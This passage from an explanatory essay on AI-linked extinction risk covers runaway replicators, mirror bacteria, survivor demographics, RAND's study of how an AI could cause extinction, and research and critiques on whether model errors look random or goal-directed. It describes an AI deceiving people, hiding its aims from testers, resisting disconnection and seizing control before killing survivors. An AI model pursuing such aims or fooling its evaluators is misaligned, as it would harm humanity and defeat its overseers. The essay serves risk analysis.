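which is still exponential, even though the worm has no new computers left to reach. Without the one-in-seven rule, growth would have stopped at one copy per machine. In practice, the computers filled up with copies and slowed down or crashed, which limited further copying. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet at the time. A friend of Morris's sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and distributed repairs within days.

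The Morris worm relied on a few fixed weaknesses, so repairing them was enough to stop it. Turchin and Denkenberger think that a future virus with some AI in it could adapt to many kinds of hardware and write emails that trick people into installing it. They imagine a state building such a virus as a weapon, which later spreads across the world, perhaps by accident. They write that an attack on billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots might cause human extinction. Such a virus could do harm only through machines that it can both reach and use to hurt people. There are few of these today, but their number would grow as robots became common.

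AI adds autonomy, which makes the case less purely accidental. A worm that searches for a new way in whenever somebody closes the old one passes the behavioural test for having a goal, at least the goal of copying itself. Any deaths would then be a side effect of that goal. Worms that exceed their creators' plans are well documented, but one that controls enough machinery to threaten humanity is hypothetical.

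#### Runaway replicators

The engineer Eric Drexler gave the best-known warning about self-copying machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecular machines that each build a copy of themselves from simple chemicals every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would have become more than 68 billion. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of chemicals long before, and Drexler's point was partly that they would. The frightening case was a tough replicator that could feed on almost anything living, because it could use the whole biosphere as material. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

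Energy also limits how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. In a 2000 analysis, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated that they would give off a lot of heat. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to finish, much longer than Drexler's two days. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner, though it is less clear whether anyone could then stop them.

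Drexler later concluded that an accident of this kind was unlikely. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A small factory fixed in one place could make large quantities of goods, including parts for more factories, without being able to live off natural materials or evolve. A machine that could move about, live off natural materials and evolve would be very difficult to build, and there would be little reason to build one. They still wanted a ban on such machines but considered new weapons a greater danger.

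Their argument rules out the most plausible trigger, since a factory robot that breaks down does not turn into a wild organism. It does not rule out someone building a replicator deliberately, or an AI system designing one for some other purpose. AI might speed up the design work and let people with less expertise do it. But nobody has built a general-purpose molecular replicator, so both the machine and AI's part in creating it are conjecture.

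#### Mirror bacteria

Biology already has self-copying systems that live off their surroundings, so a 2024 warning from biologists deserves more weight. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science*, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists argued that nobody should create such an organism unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe.

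Ordinary bacteria can double in number in less than an hour under good conditions, but food shortages and other organisms that eat, infect or fight them keep their populations down. Many of these defences work by recognising the shape of molecules. The scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators might not recognise a mirror bacterium, which would remove much of what normally limits a population. Food would still limit its growth, but it is uncertain by how much. The organism could not use many ordinary nutrients, though the scientists thought it might find enough to survive in a wide range of environments. They warned of lethal infections in people, animals and plants.

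No mirror bacterium exists, and the scientists thought creating one was probably at least a decade away. AI might shorten that time by speeding up research in general, but its role is speculative. The biological reasoning rests on well-established facts about immunity and ecology, although nobody can test the conclusion directly without creating the dangerous organism. Several signers of the warning had been working toward mirror life and changed their minds after looking at the risks.

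## What it takes to kill everyone

If a mirror bacterium killed nine people in ten, it would be the worst disaster in history, but more than 800 million people would still be alive. Discussions of AI often blur the difference between a disaster like this and extinction. In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within ten years, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed several well-known estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to doom. Some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Elon Musk's 20% and the 10–25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for a catastrophic outcome may therefore refer to different events.

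### From 8.2 billion to fewer than a thousand

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

people, roughly the population of San Francisco. It helps to count how many times the population would have to fall by 90%. One such loss leaves 820 million people, four leave 820,000, and seven leave 820. A disease that kills 99.99% of humanity has therefore caused only four of the seven losses needed to leave fewer than a thousand people.

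No recorded disaster has come close to killing everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes, cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but that loss was limited to two continents. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. One group of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, which would still leave about 3 billion alive.

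People who have survived several successive losses of nine tenths of the population probably live somewhere remote, have stores of food or, in a pandemic, are resistant to the disease, so the same cause is less likely to kill nine tenths of them again. But they will also have lost hospitals, fertiliser and trade, which makes them more vulnerable to other causes of death. Whether humanity recovers depends partly on how many people are left when the original cause stops.

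### The smallest population that could recover

A species' minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to last. A smaller group can die out from inbreeding and bad luck even if nothing is attacking it. Estimates for humans vary widely, and several of the most detailed come from people planning voyages to other stars.

*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year space voyage in which births and deaths depended partly on chance and a disaster killed 30% of the crew in year 2500. A starting crew of 98 was enough for every simulated voyage to succeed. With 25 couples and a ban on all inbreeding, about half the crews died out. The simulated crews followed strict rules about who could have children and when, which survivors of a real catastrophe probably would not.

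The number of children per woman mattered more than the size of the crew. When the rules fixed the average at two, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage, and even a crew of 14,000 died out by around year 1300. Demographers usually say that a population needs 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* that this figure ignores random differences in how many children people have, which matter a great deal in a small population. Chance also affects the balance of the sexes. If an isolated band has ten babies, the probability that they are all boys or all girls is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. With a hundred babies, it is practically zero.

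The figure of 14,000 comes from the anthropologist Cameron Smith. *HERITAGE* (2017), an earlier paper on the program that Marin and Beluffi used, reports his finding that a crew of 150 would always be on the verge of extinction if a large disaster struck. Research on Neanderthals has produced a similar range. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* simulated populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 individuals. Inbreeding as harmful as it is in modern humans threatened almost none of them except those that started with 50. *Living on the edge* counts a Neanderthal population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, but that threshold is an assumption taken from ecology, so it is not evidence that 4,000 people would be doomed.

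Luisa Rodriguez, who studied for the Forethought Foundation whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people. Rodriguez notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew quickly all the same. (Those 350 people lived among much larger populations, with markets and farms around them, so their case says more about genes than about survival after a collapse.)

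The difference between 98 and 14,000 is only about two successive losses of 90%. On any of these estimates, the 820,000 survivors of the imagined disease would be enough to recover if they could find food and one another.

### Whether scattered survivors would last

Rodriguez considers whether each of three catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation. Rodriguez thinks extinction would be "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died and infrastructure survived, very unlikely if 90% died and a nuclear winter followed, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% died. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

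The argument relies on what Rodriguez calls a grace period, in which leftover food, fuel and tools would keep some people alive for years while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. The Franklin expedition is some reason to doubt this. More than a hundred of its men died in the Arctic in the 1840s because they did not know how to hunt there, although the Inuit had lived there for thousands of years. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, many of whom would not have to learn much.

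Survivors would also be spread out. If there are k groups and each independently has a probability w of dying out, the probability that all of them die out is wᵏ. Rodriguez works this out for 8 million survivors. If they form 800 groups of 10,000 and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they form eight groups of a million with the same chance each, the probability is 92%, though Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group of a million would be so likely to die out.

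Rodriguez warns that the groups' fates would not really be independent, since a bad enough winter would affect everyone. Suppose that some shared cause kills every group with probability s, and that otherwise their fates are independent. The probability of extinction becomes

s + (1 − s) × wᵏ.

If there is a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group of people, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. With hundreds of groups, nearly all of the danger comes from such a shared cause. To cause extinction, then, a catastrophe needs some way of reaching people who have no contact with one another.

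These are rough estimates. Rodriguez spent about an hour on several parts of the question and calls the work a first step. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a more pessimistic study, concludes that the population would be unlikely to recover fully after a major global catastrophe. The two views are compatible, because a population can stay small for thousands of years without dying out. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the probability of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 per year. At that rate the risk over 10,000 years would be about 1%, although Seth Baum, a risk researcher, cautions that the estimate does not account for the weak points of modern civilisation.

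### Origin, scaling and endgame

A catastrophe has to get past three kinds of defence before it causes extinction, according to Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. People may prevent it from starting, they may stop it before it becomes global, and some may survive it even then. The paper calls the matching stages origin, scaling and endgame. If c is the probability that the catastrophe starts, g the probability that it then becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone, the probability of extinction is

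p = c × g × e.

For example, if c and g are both 10% and e is 1%, p is 1 in 10,000. Raising e to 50% makes p 50 times as large without making the catastrophe more likely.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify a catastrophe's origin by how many people were involved, whether those people foresaw the harm, and whether they intended it. They classify its scaling by how the damage grows. An asteroid strike is already large when the damage begins, a nuclear war spreads through a few steps that each have huge effects, and an epidemic grows through many small ones. For the endgame, they distinguish five ways a global catastrophe could end the species.

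| Endgame | How it ends the species | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquity | It is everywhere that people could be | A burst of gamma rays from space |
| Vector | People carry it wherever they go | A sufficiently deadly pandemic |
| Agency | Somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone | An AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering |
| Habitat | The environment can no longer support people | A long winter after an asteroid strike |
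| Capability | Society loses an ability it needs and dies out much later | A collapse from which people never recover |

Two of the paper's examples correspond closely to the two AI pathways. In one, a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and the resulting nuclear winter leaves the planet unable to feed people. In the other, an AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills humanity before anyone can interfere with its objectives. Both scale through a few very large steps, but their endgames differ. After the war, e depends on how long the winter lasts and how many places escape the worst of it, while in the AI case it depends on whether the system can find any survivors.

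Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "accident" differently from the narrow sense used so far, to mean a harm that a small group triggers unintentionally but that somebody had foreseen as possible. They class the dangerous AI agent as an "unseen" risk because, when they wrote, nobody knew of a learning method that could produce one. Because there have been so many warnings, a takeover would now be closer to their definition of an accident, even though an AI system would be steering toward it.

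### The RAND study

The most direct attempt to check whether AI could kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Michael Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would have refuted this hypothesis.

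Vermeer and his colleagues considered only human extinction. They took three threats often described as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out how an AI system might exploit each. They asked "only whether it could succeed in such an attempt", not how likely it was to make one.

The team found no plausible way for an AI system to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but adds that it would badly damage humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

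The RAND researchers were less sure about pathogens. According to their report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they could not establish that a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not "rule out the possibility". In his article, Vermeer goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI system would have to reach them some other way.

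Experts on pandemics also disagree about this. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural disease causing human extinction by itself. For engineered organisms, he cites one paper that calls the probability extremely low and a book by the philosopher Toby Ord that puts it at 1 in 30 over a century.

The clearest threat was a mass release of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide. Vermeer argues that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move toward the poles. But these gases can last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a large enough release would make everywhere on Earth too hot to live in. The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable. The team added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

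From the three cases, the team drew up a list of four capabilities that an AI system would need in order to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and fail to notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI system lacked any one of these four. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all of them, "perhaps even unintentionally".

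### Whether it could happen by accident

Vermeer states that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". He uses "accident" narrowly, since he accepts that people might build the dangerous system without meaning to. If he is right about extinction in general, the accidental pathway can be set aside, at least when asking whether everyone would die.

The study does support part of that conclusion. An attacker who chooses the most damaging targets should do at least as much harm as a malfunction that uses the same weapons. If the deliberate launch of every warhead would leave survivors, an accidental launch almost certainly would too. The false alarms and flawed war-game models described earlier could help start a war that killed billions, but if the team's estimate of nuclear winter is right, such a war would not by itself end the species.

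The same reasoning doesn't work for threats that the team left out. For each of the three threats it examined, the team started from an AI system that was trying to kill everyone, so it makes sense that the requirements include an objective to cause extinction. To find out whether an accident could cause extinction, researchers would have to start from a failure, such as an escaped organism or an industrial process that nobody can stop, and ask how far the damage could go before something stopped it. If somebody created a mirror bacterium and it spread as biologists fear, it would need none of the four capabilities, since it would spread without an objective, deception or maintenance.

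The report's wording is more careful than Vermeer's. As The Sociable quotes it, the report limits its claim to "the three scenarios examined in this study", in which extinction would not be plausible without an actor who sought it.

The team concluded that nobody could produce enough of the gases unintentionally, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. The argument also assumes that those observers would stop the work if they saw it. People have known for decades that burning coal and oil warms the planet, and they have kept doing it openly without anyone intending the harm. But when chemists warned in the 1970s that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed within about 15 years to phase them out. Warming severe enough to threaten extinction would give governments a far stronger reason to act, so the team is probably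 right about a world in which people still run the factories. The team gives no reason to expect the same in the machine economy, where people who saw the danger could no longer stop production.

Even a goal-directed system might cause human extinction without aiming to. In MIRI's scenario, a superintelligence overheats Earth as a side effect of building more factories. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise describes a system that makes large-scale changes to the environment and causes extinction through "indifference to human survival".

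### An AI in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns the public about such risks, replied to the RAND team that an attacker doesn't have to start by killing everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Netherlands then surrendered because its leaders thought further resistance was pointless. An AI system could similarly take control with limited force, or through persuasion and money, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also objects that the team had no reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three familiar methods.

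If an AI system already controls the world, several of the team's obstacles disappear. It would have no need to hide its factories from inspectors who work for it. It could also wait until machines could do all the maintenance before it let the last engineers die. Even a weak threat becomes serious over a long enough period. If humanity has a probability h of dying out in any one year, its chance of lasting t years is

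(1 − h)ᵗ.

With h at 1%, this falls to less than 1% after 500 years.

In the Observatory's example, Allied armies ended the occupation of the Netherlands after five years, but an AI system's control would have to be permanent. That is uncertain if rival AI systems exist or if people can still switch it off. The Observatory also writes that extinction would follow "if desired". Its reply shows that the RAND team overestimated how much a goal-directed AI would have to do at once, but whether the AI would then kill everyone still depends on how much it cares about people and how few resources it would need to spare them.

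### Pursuit and its exceptions

The most general argument for treating goal-directed AI as the greater extinction threat is that it can go after survivors. If the first attempt leaves 800,000 people alive, an agent can look for them, work out how they survived and try something else. An accident cannot do this, so it causes extinction only if whatever it released kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly argue that a deadly process that is neither everywhere nor carried by people would reach everyone only by extraordinary bad luck. They set that possibility aside as too unlikely, which leaves deliberate actors, and add that such an actor could anticipate people's plans for survival.

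Epidemics are a good example of how accidents burn out. Let R₀ be the average number of people whom the first patient infects. In the simplest textbook model, the share x of people who are never infected satisfies

x = e^(−R₀ × (1 − x)).

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the endgame probability. If R₀ is 3, about 6% of people escape infection. Even if R₀ is 10, about 0.0045% escape, or roughly 370,000 people worldwide. The epidemic ends because patients stop meeting anyone new to infect, and by then some people have never met a patient. The model assumes that everybody mixes freely and nobody takes precautions, so in reality more people would probably escape. It also assumes that contacts become rarer as people die, and that the disease spreads only between people.

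An agent's pursuit of survivors can also end before everyone is dead. The Sociable reports that the RAND team thought the infrastructure on which AI depends "would almost certainly shut down" after enough deaths. An AI system that killed the people who run its power stations would lose its electricity before it reached the last villages. Pursuit therefore gives an agent an advantage only if it can already operate without human labour when the killing begins. No AI system can do this today.

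There are three kinds of exception to the claim that an accident can't reach everyone. The first is a process that persists. An organism that lived in soil, water or animals would not die out when people stopped meeting one another, and an isolated community would face it again every year. The formula for an AI in no hurry then applies, even though no one is deliberately waiting. This is why mirror bacteria are a more serious candidate for causing extinction than an ordinary pandemic. The machine economy also persists, because continuing is profitable.

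Other processes cover the whole planet. Waste heat or a long-lived gas would reach survivors even if nobody knew where they were. The greenhouse gases in the RAND study work this way, and The Sociable lists only three minimum requirements for that scenario, leaving out the ability to operate without people. An AI system might need intent to plan and hide the release, but it would not have to hunt anyone afterwards.

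The last kind of exception is a catastrophe that destroys what survivors need, so that people it leaves unharmed at first may starve later. Their survival depends mostly on whether their food lasts longer than the damage. Rodriguez expects extreme cooling from known causes to last between one and ten years, and expects some survivors to live on stored food, fishing and adapted farming until the climate recovers. Damage that lasted for centuries would outlast any stored food. To kill everyone, it would also have to be severe almost everywhere, because a single region where crops still grew could support far more than the minimum viable population.

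Two catastrophes can also cause extinction together when neither would alone. The RAND report, as The Sociable quotes it, warns of a high risk of extinction "even with a viable surviving human population", because that population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. An accident could cause the first disaster and something unrelated the second. The long history of the genus *Homo* suggests that natural disasters would usually be far enough apart for the population to recover. The gap could be much shorter if the first disaster caused the second, for example if a war left nobody to guard laboratories that held dangerous organisms.

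## Whether model errors look random or goal-directed

An AI system that searched the world for survivors would have to keep the same aim for months or years. Bostrom and MIRI assume that an advanced system would be that consistent, but in 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently, an idea he called the hot mess theory. People, for example, are the most intelligent animals on Earth, yet they change their minds, want incompatible things and undermine their own plans. If the theory is right, the failures of advanced AI should look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

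### The survey behind the conjecture

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, living creatures, famous people and organisations. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entry's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entries that ranked higher for intelligence usually ranked lower for coherence.

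The survey is evidence about the raters' opinions. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and noted that a clever creature may seem incoherent only because observers do not understand its plans.

A less coherent agent may also be more dangerous if it is more capable. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. By this measure, an agent with ten times the capability of another and half the coherent share is still five times as effective. A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong writer RobertM, argued that a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to nematodes than next to humans,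 even if nematodes are more coherent.

### How error-incoherence works

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the opinions with measurements. Their method is to give a model the same question many times and compare the answers. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Then

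Error = Bias² + Variance,

and error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error.

Suppose two models repeatedly take a test of ten questions, each with four options, and both answer 70% correctly. Model A always gets the same seven questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. Model B picks the right option 70% of the time on every question and each wrong option 10% of the time. Each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer's numbers. A wrong answer has an error of 2 and a right one has an error of 0, so both models have an average error of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

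Model A's answers to a question never vary, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Model B's average answer, with the correct option first, is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This gives

Bias² = 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12,

Variance = 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48,

and an error-incoherence of 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. (Hägele and colleagues mostly report a version that uses logarithms, but found similar patterns with this one.)

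A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would look like Model A, but so would one that had learned three false facts. A low score is therefore expected from goal-directed failure, but it does not show that the model has a goal.

### What Hägele and colleagues found

Hägele and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models, all current in the summer of 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open Chinese models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond if people wanted to disconnect it. Each model attempted every item at least 30 times.

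The clearest result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This held for all the models and kinds of task. In an extreme case the researchers chose as an illustration, Sonnet 4 switched between opposite answers to a question about disconnection almost every time it answered.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, made the errors of every model except Sonnet 4 slightly more consistent.

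The effect of model size on error consistency depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues sorted the general-knowledge questions by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on the easy questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest group. Larger Gemma 3 models from Google also made less consistent errors on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models from Meta did not. Larger models made fewer errors overall in every family.

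Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If Model B averaged eight answers, its variance would fall from 0.48 to 0.06, and its error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to about 0.33. But averaging works only before anyone acts on an answer, so it can't help once an agent has deleted a database.

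### A network trained to imitate an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to behave like an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the best value of something. They used the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

which has the shape of a bowl. Here x is a point with four coordinates, b is the bottom of the bowl, and A sets how steep the sides are in each direction. A standard algorithm walks downhill to b. The researchers recorded 20,000 of its walks and trained networks with between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers to predict the next step. Each network then made its own walks of 2,048 steps, with every step starting from wherever the last one had ended.

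Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. That would be reassuring if it also held for powerful AI systems, because their failures would come more from pursuing the right goal unreliably than from pursuing a wrong one.

RobertM objects that the small networks missed the bottom because they were unable to follow the path, not because they had a different goal. This seems right, since every walk in the training data led toward b and nothing in it would have taught a network another goal. The experiment shows how skill at a correctly specified task improves with network size, but it cannot show what happens when the specification is wrong.

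The researchers say as much themselves. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec.

Bias has two parts. The first is the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe the second gap was small in their tasks. A more capable model should come closer to what its training rewarded, which reduces the variance and the first part of the bias but does not correct a badly chosen reward. Suppose the reward's fault contributes a fixed 0.02 to the error, and everything else contributes 0.98 in a weak model and 0.01 in a strong one. The fault then accounts for 2% of the weak model's error and two thirds of the strong model's. Hägele and colleagues worry that when the reward is badly chosen, the misspecified goal would come to dominate. Their results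 would then support concern about reward hacking, and the most capable systems would fail consistently.

### The industrial accident and its critics

In their blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues illustrate an inconsistent failure with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. They think future failures may look more like this than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for.

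The paper's theoretical reason for doubting that language models will easily become optimisers is that systems which optimise one fixed thing are a vanishingly small part of all possible systems. Claude, in a reply included in RobertM's critique, pointed out that systems able to produce grammatical English are just as rare, and that companies built them anyway by training for it. One of the paper's authors accepted the comparison and answered that every interesting property takes hard work to produce, including being an optimiser. AI companies now put great effort into training models to finish long and difficult tasks, and the theoretical argument has little bearing on systems whose developers are doing that work.

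#### A ratio can hide a very capable system

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails. RobertM imagines a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It almost never fails, but it scores as almost entirely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so the measure could count even a system that plays well as inconsistent.

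Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more specific problem when they repeated the calculations. When each answer is a single letter, the headline version of the measure is approximately

(share of answers that differ from the model's usual answer) / (share of answers that are wrong).

A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine has an error-incoherence of 1.0, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125, even though both depart from their usual answer equally often. The measure has a similar problem on the software tasks. If a model's code passes a particular test in a share p of its runs, the error on that test is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is exactly p, so the model appears more incoherent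 as it passes more reliably.

This could produce a rise with model size even if larger models were steadier in every ordinary sense. Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same data, including how often two answers to a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The original result can still hold, because larger models can contradict themselves less often while inconsistency makes up a larger share of the few errors that remain. But it does not show that models become more erratic as they grow.

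This objection is weaker against the finding about length. Models were less accurate on the questions that took the longest reasoning. Lower accuracy by itself would tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose.

#### Mixed results and harder questions

RobertM also thinks that the paper's summary emphasised the wrong results. He went through the experiments and found that larger models were usually at least as consistent as smaller ones. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly in the hardest. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between model size and incoherence as inconsistent, which is fair.

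Another LessWrong reader questioned why longer attempts end in more varied answers. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support. Long attempts at such a question would vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering it. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. The correlation would still hold, though, and real work may contain many questions of this kind. An engineer who gives an agent a week-long task cares that the results vary, even if the variation comes partly from the task.

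#### Systems that deceive their testers

None of the experiments included a system that was hiding its aims. One of the paper's authors replied that such a system would fit the framework well, because consistently causing an outcome that people did not want would count as bias. This is true once the system acts on its aims, but during a test it would have every reason to give the expected answers. The only errors left to measure would be its occasional slips, which would probably vary from one attempt to the next, so it could score close to 1, the most reassuring result, despite its hidden aims.

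#### What the authors conceded

In a comment under the critique, one of the paper's authors agreed with some of it, writing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The paper had not studied how few errors models make, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

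The first version of the blog post said that the results "are evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. The current version calls them "a piece of evidence". It also calls the finding about long tasks the most robust and says that the relationship with intelligence is inconsistent.

A commenter gave what is probably the best argument for the paper's relevance. If AI systems become skilled faster than they acquire the right goals, a skilled system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, because it pursues the same goal throughout. Failures that vary from one attempt to the next would be evidence against skill outpacing goals in this way. The commenter considered such failures "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, but thought it was good that someone had found a way to study the question at all.

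### Measurements from late 2026

The models that Hägele and colleagues tested are now well behind the best ones. Several studies from autumn 2026 measure consistency in newer systems, though they use measures other than error-incoherence.

In their own experiment, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with clear or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, each question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. On average, a model held the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means it never contradicted itself. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. But the questions were short and most of the models answered without extended reasoning, so the experiment provides little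 evidence about the long tasks on which Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency.

Graham and colleagues also tested models that researchers had trained to misbehave, for use as stand-ins for misaligned AI. These were far less stable. Graham's team asked one of them 20 times who it was, and its answers fell into five incompatible identities. Experiments on such models may therefore reveal little about a system that is both misaligned and consistent.

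On long tasks, the newest models still vary a good deal from run to run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents tasks in programs they had not seen before and ran each task five times. The typical spread between runs of the same task was 7 points for GPT-6 Astra, 14 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 still had the steadiest overall score because its good and bad runs cancelled out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 agent tasks under identical conditions and found that results varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest agent and 46% for the least steady. Most tasks came out almost the same each time.

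Other results suggest that much failure is repeatable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared plain versions of tasks with versions that contained added hazards. The five models that did best on the plain versions solved about 93% of them, but only 46% of the versions with combined hazards. For all 13 models that made four attempts, tasks that the model no longer solved in any attempt accounted for more of the loss than tasks it still solved sometimes. Four failures in a row are consistent as pass/fail results, although the agent may have gone wrong in a different way each time. They are also more naturally explained by the task being too hard than by a hidden goal.

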